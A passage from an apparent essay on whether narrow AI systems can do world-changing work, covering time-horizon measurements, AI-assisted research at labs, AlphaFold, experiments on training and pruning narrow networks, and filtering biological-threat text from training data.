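Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours will complete 80% of ten-hour tasks.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the best models' horizons as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon at about a working week by November, doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

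The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons, which measure how long a task a system can complete, also depend on the kind of work. In July 2025 METR estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks.

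AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's November figures, which were very uneven. The table shows them beside METR's results.

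| Work | How agents did |
|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person about a working week (METR) | Completed about half |
| Checks on training runs at OpenAI | Succeeded at 79% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI | Completed 46% |
| Complex programming at OpenAI, for running trained models | Failed at 75% |
| New tests of AI, designed for METR's researchers | Produced none that staff found useful |

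The agents did about as well on METR's week-long tasks as on OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam had to infer the METR horizons from models' general benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the gap is believable because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and ordinary work often doesn't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's offices, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

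A system can be poor at open-ended research and still have a large effect on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, the models are contributing much as the operators at Oak Ridge did, on a far larger scale, while people remain responsible for the overall plan.

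### AlphaFold and the people who use it

AlphaFold works only on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment.

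The program first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues, calculates where the atoms should be, and estimates how accurate each part of the structure is. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

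People did the planning for AlphaFold. Biologists had spent half a century measuring the protein shapes that the network learned from, and DeepMind's researchers chose a problem that already had a clear measure of success and a regular competition. A biologist who uses AlphaFold today still has to decide which protein matters, what its shape might explain and which experiment to do next.

AlphaFold is good evidence that a system can have a large effect on science without general planning. But it solved a step that people had already isolated and knew how to score. For premise 4, somebody would have to reduce a world-altering task to steps of that kind.

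### Learning one skill by learning several

AlphaFold learned its skill from data about proteins. Other skills may be harder to learn from such narrow data. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied this problem with an artificial task so that they knew exactly which skills depended on which.

The network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first few are control digits, each assigned to its own group of the remaining digits. If one control digit is on, the network must output whether its group contains an odd or even number of ones. If several are on, it must do this for all their groups combined. For example, suppose group A is 1, 0, 1 and group B is 1, 1, 1. A has two ones (even) and B has three (odd). Together they have five, so the answer to the combined problem is odd. A network that can already solve A and B separately only needs to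 learn that an even number plus an odd number is odd.

The main experiment used four groups of four digits, scattered among 64 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four single-group tasks and the combined task, with the combined task making up only a fifth of the examples. Of these networks, 27 learned the combined task. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

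The combined task is hard to learn directly because a network that tracks only 15 of the 16 relevant digits does no better than guessing, since the last digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. The single-group tasks let a network find the small groups first and then combine them.

This account predicts that depth helps, because an early layer can work out the four small answers and a later one can combine them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn much faster than those with one, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40, compared with 19). But the networks with one hidden layer also benefited from the mixture, so combining answers in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

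In this experiment, "broad" training meant also training on the parts of the target skill. The networks did not have to learn anything unrelated to that skill. By analogy, a developer who wanted an AI skilled only in chemistry might have to teach it algebra and statistics, but would have no reason to teach it persuasion. The AI would have to learn general planning only if planning is part of chemistry, and Ngo and Yudkowsky could not agree on whether it is. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars learn to drive without being trained on the large body of text that language models need.

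### Cutting a narrow system out of a broad one

A developer could also train a broad network and then remove what the job doesn't require. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained a network on two families of these puzzles and tried to preserve its ability to solve the first while removing its ability to solve the second. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the network's error on the first family, and then pruned (removed) the neurons that mattered least.

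The network had not stored the two skills in separate places. Performance on the wanted puzzles fell quickly as pruning removed neurons. A little extra training restored it, but often restored some of the unwanted skill too. The overlap varied between networks with different random starting values, and in some of them pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

Michaud and colleagues got a cleaner separation by training the network further on the wanted puzzles with an added penalty:

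total loss = error on the wanted puzzles + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's connection strengths)

The sum Σ runs over all neurons, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because of the square root, the pressure on a neuron does not ease as its connections get weaker, so the connections of a neuron that contributes little shrink all the way to zero. After this treatment, the researchers could remove more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and could not recover the unwanted one.

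A further experiment compared pruning with two other ways to make a small specialist network: training a small network from scratch, and distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one's outputs. On one test, the networks had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. For the same amount of data, pruned networks could be smaller than those made by the other methods, and only pruning worked reliably with fewer than 25 neurons.

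The second test was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model with about a billion parameters, the adjustable values in a network, and trained it a little more on Python. It did better than networks of similar size trained from scratch or by distillation on the same amount of data. However, the pruned model had the advantage of keeping some of what it had learned in its general training. The comparison is useful to someone who already has a general model, but it does not show that building one first takes less computation.

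After enough further training, removing parts of the language model at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. That suggests that the model had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that this method could find. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what else the pruned language models could do. This limitation matters more for safety, because a smaller model that still predicts Python well may have kept many other abilities.

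Today's models could be broad for two reasons. They may have learned a large collection of separate skills, in which case engineers should in principle be able to move the ones they want into a specialist model. Or they may have learned a single general method, in which case a specialist as strong as the general model may be very hard to build.

### Adding mathematics and leaving out biology

Researchers can also test how separate a model's abilities are by improving one and measuring the others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, science questions, programming and planning tasks for agents. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains.

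These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at other subjects, while those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, generalised well to other domains.

The same mathematical material could produce a narrower or a broader improvement, depending on how the model learned from it. This complicates efforts to build a model that excels only at mathematics, because reinforcement learning, which produced the broader improvement, has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics. But Qwen3-14B already had broad abilities before the experiment, like a child who can already reason when chess lessons start. Reinforcement learning may have made those abilities easier to use without creating new ones. A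 network trained only on mathematics from the start might have had no other abilities to improve.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models had much less knowledge of biological threats than models trained on unfiltered data, but did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

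Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the models' ability to apply it. They could still use the information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool.

General planning would be far harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of dangerous viruses. A program can recognise most documents about such viruses by their vocabulary, but people make and revise plans in novels, histories, recipes and emails, and removing all such text would leave little to train a model on.

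### The closest match to a human savant

A general-purpose model with exceptional mathematical skill probably comes closest to a prodigious savant. It has a wide range of ordinary abilities, one skill far above most of the others, and trouble with long, loosely defined work. AlphaFold is much narrower than any savant. A pruned network is like a patient with a brain injury, and a model trained on data with the biology filtered out is like an educated person who never studied biology.

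Even the closest human match is not very close. The leading models have a high general level, doing well at nearly every academic subject, and their weaknesses can shrink a lot from one model to the next. No one has shown that they can't plan. They plan well enough to finish many week-long programming tasks, and some of their failures in research may come from poor judgement about which ideas are promising rather than an inability to plan.

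The system that most resembles a savant is therefore a poor candidate for a weak pivotal act, since the next round of training may remove its most reassuring weakness. AlphaFold is much less like a savant and is easier to trust. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and more training on that task would not teach it to run a laboratory.
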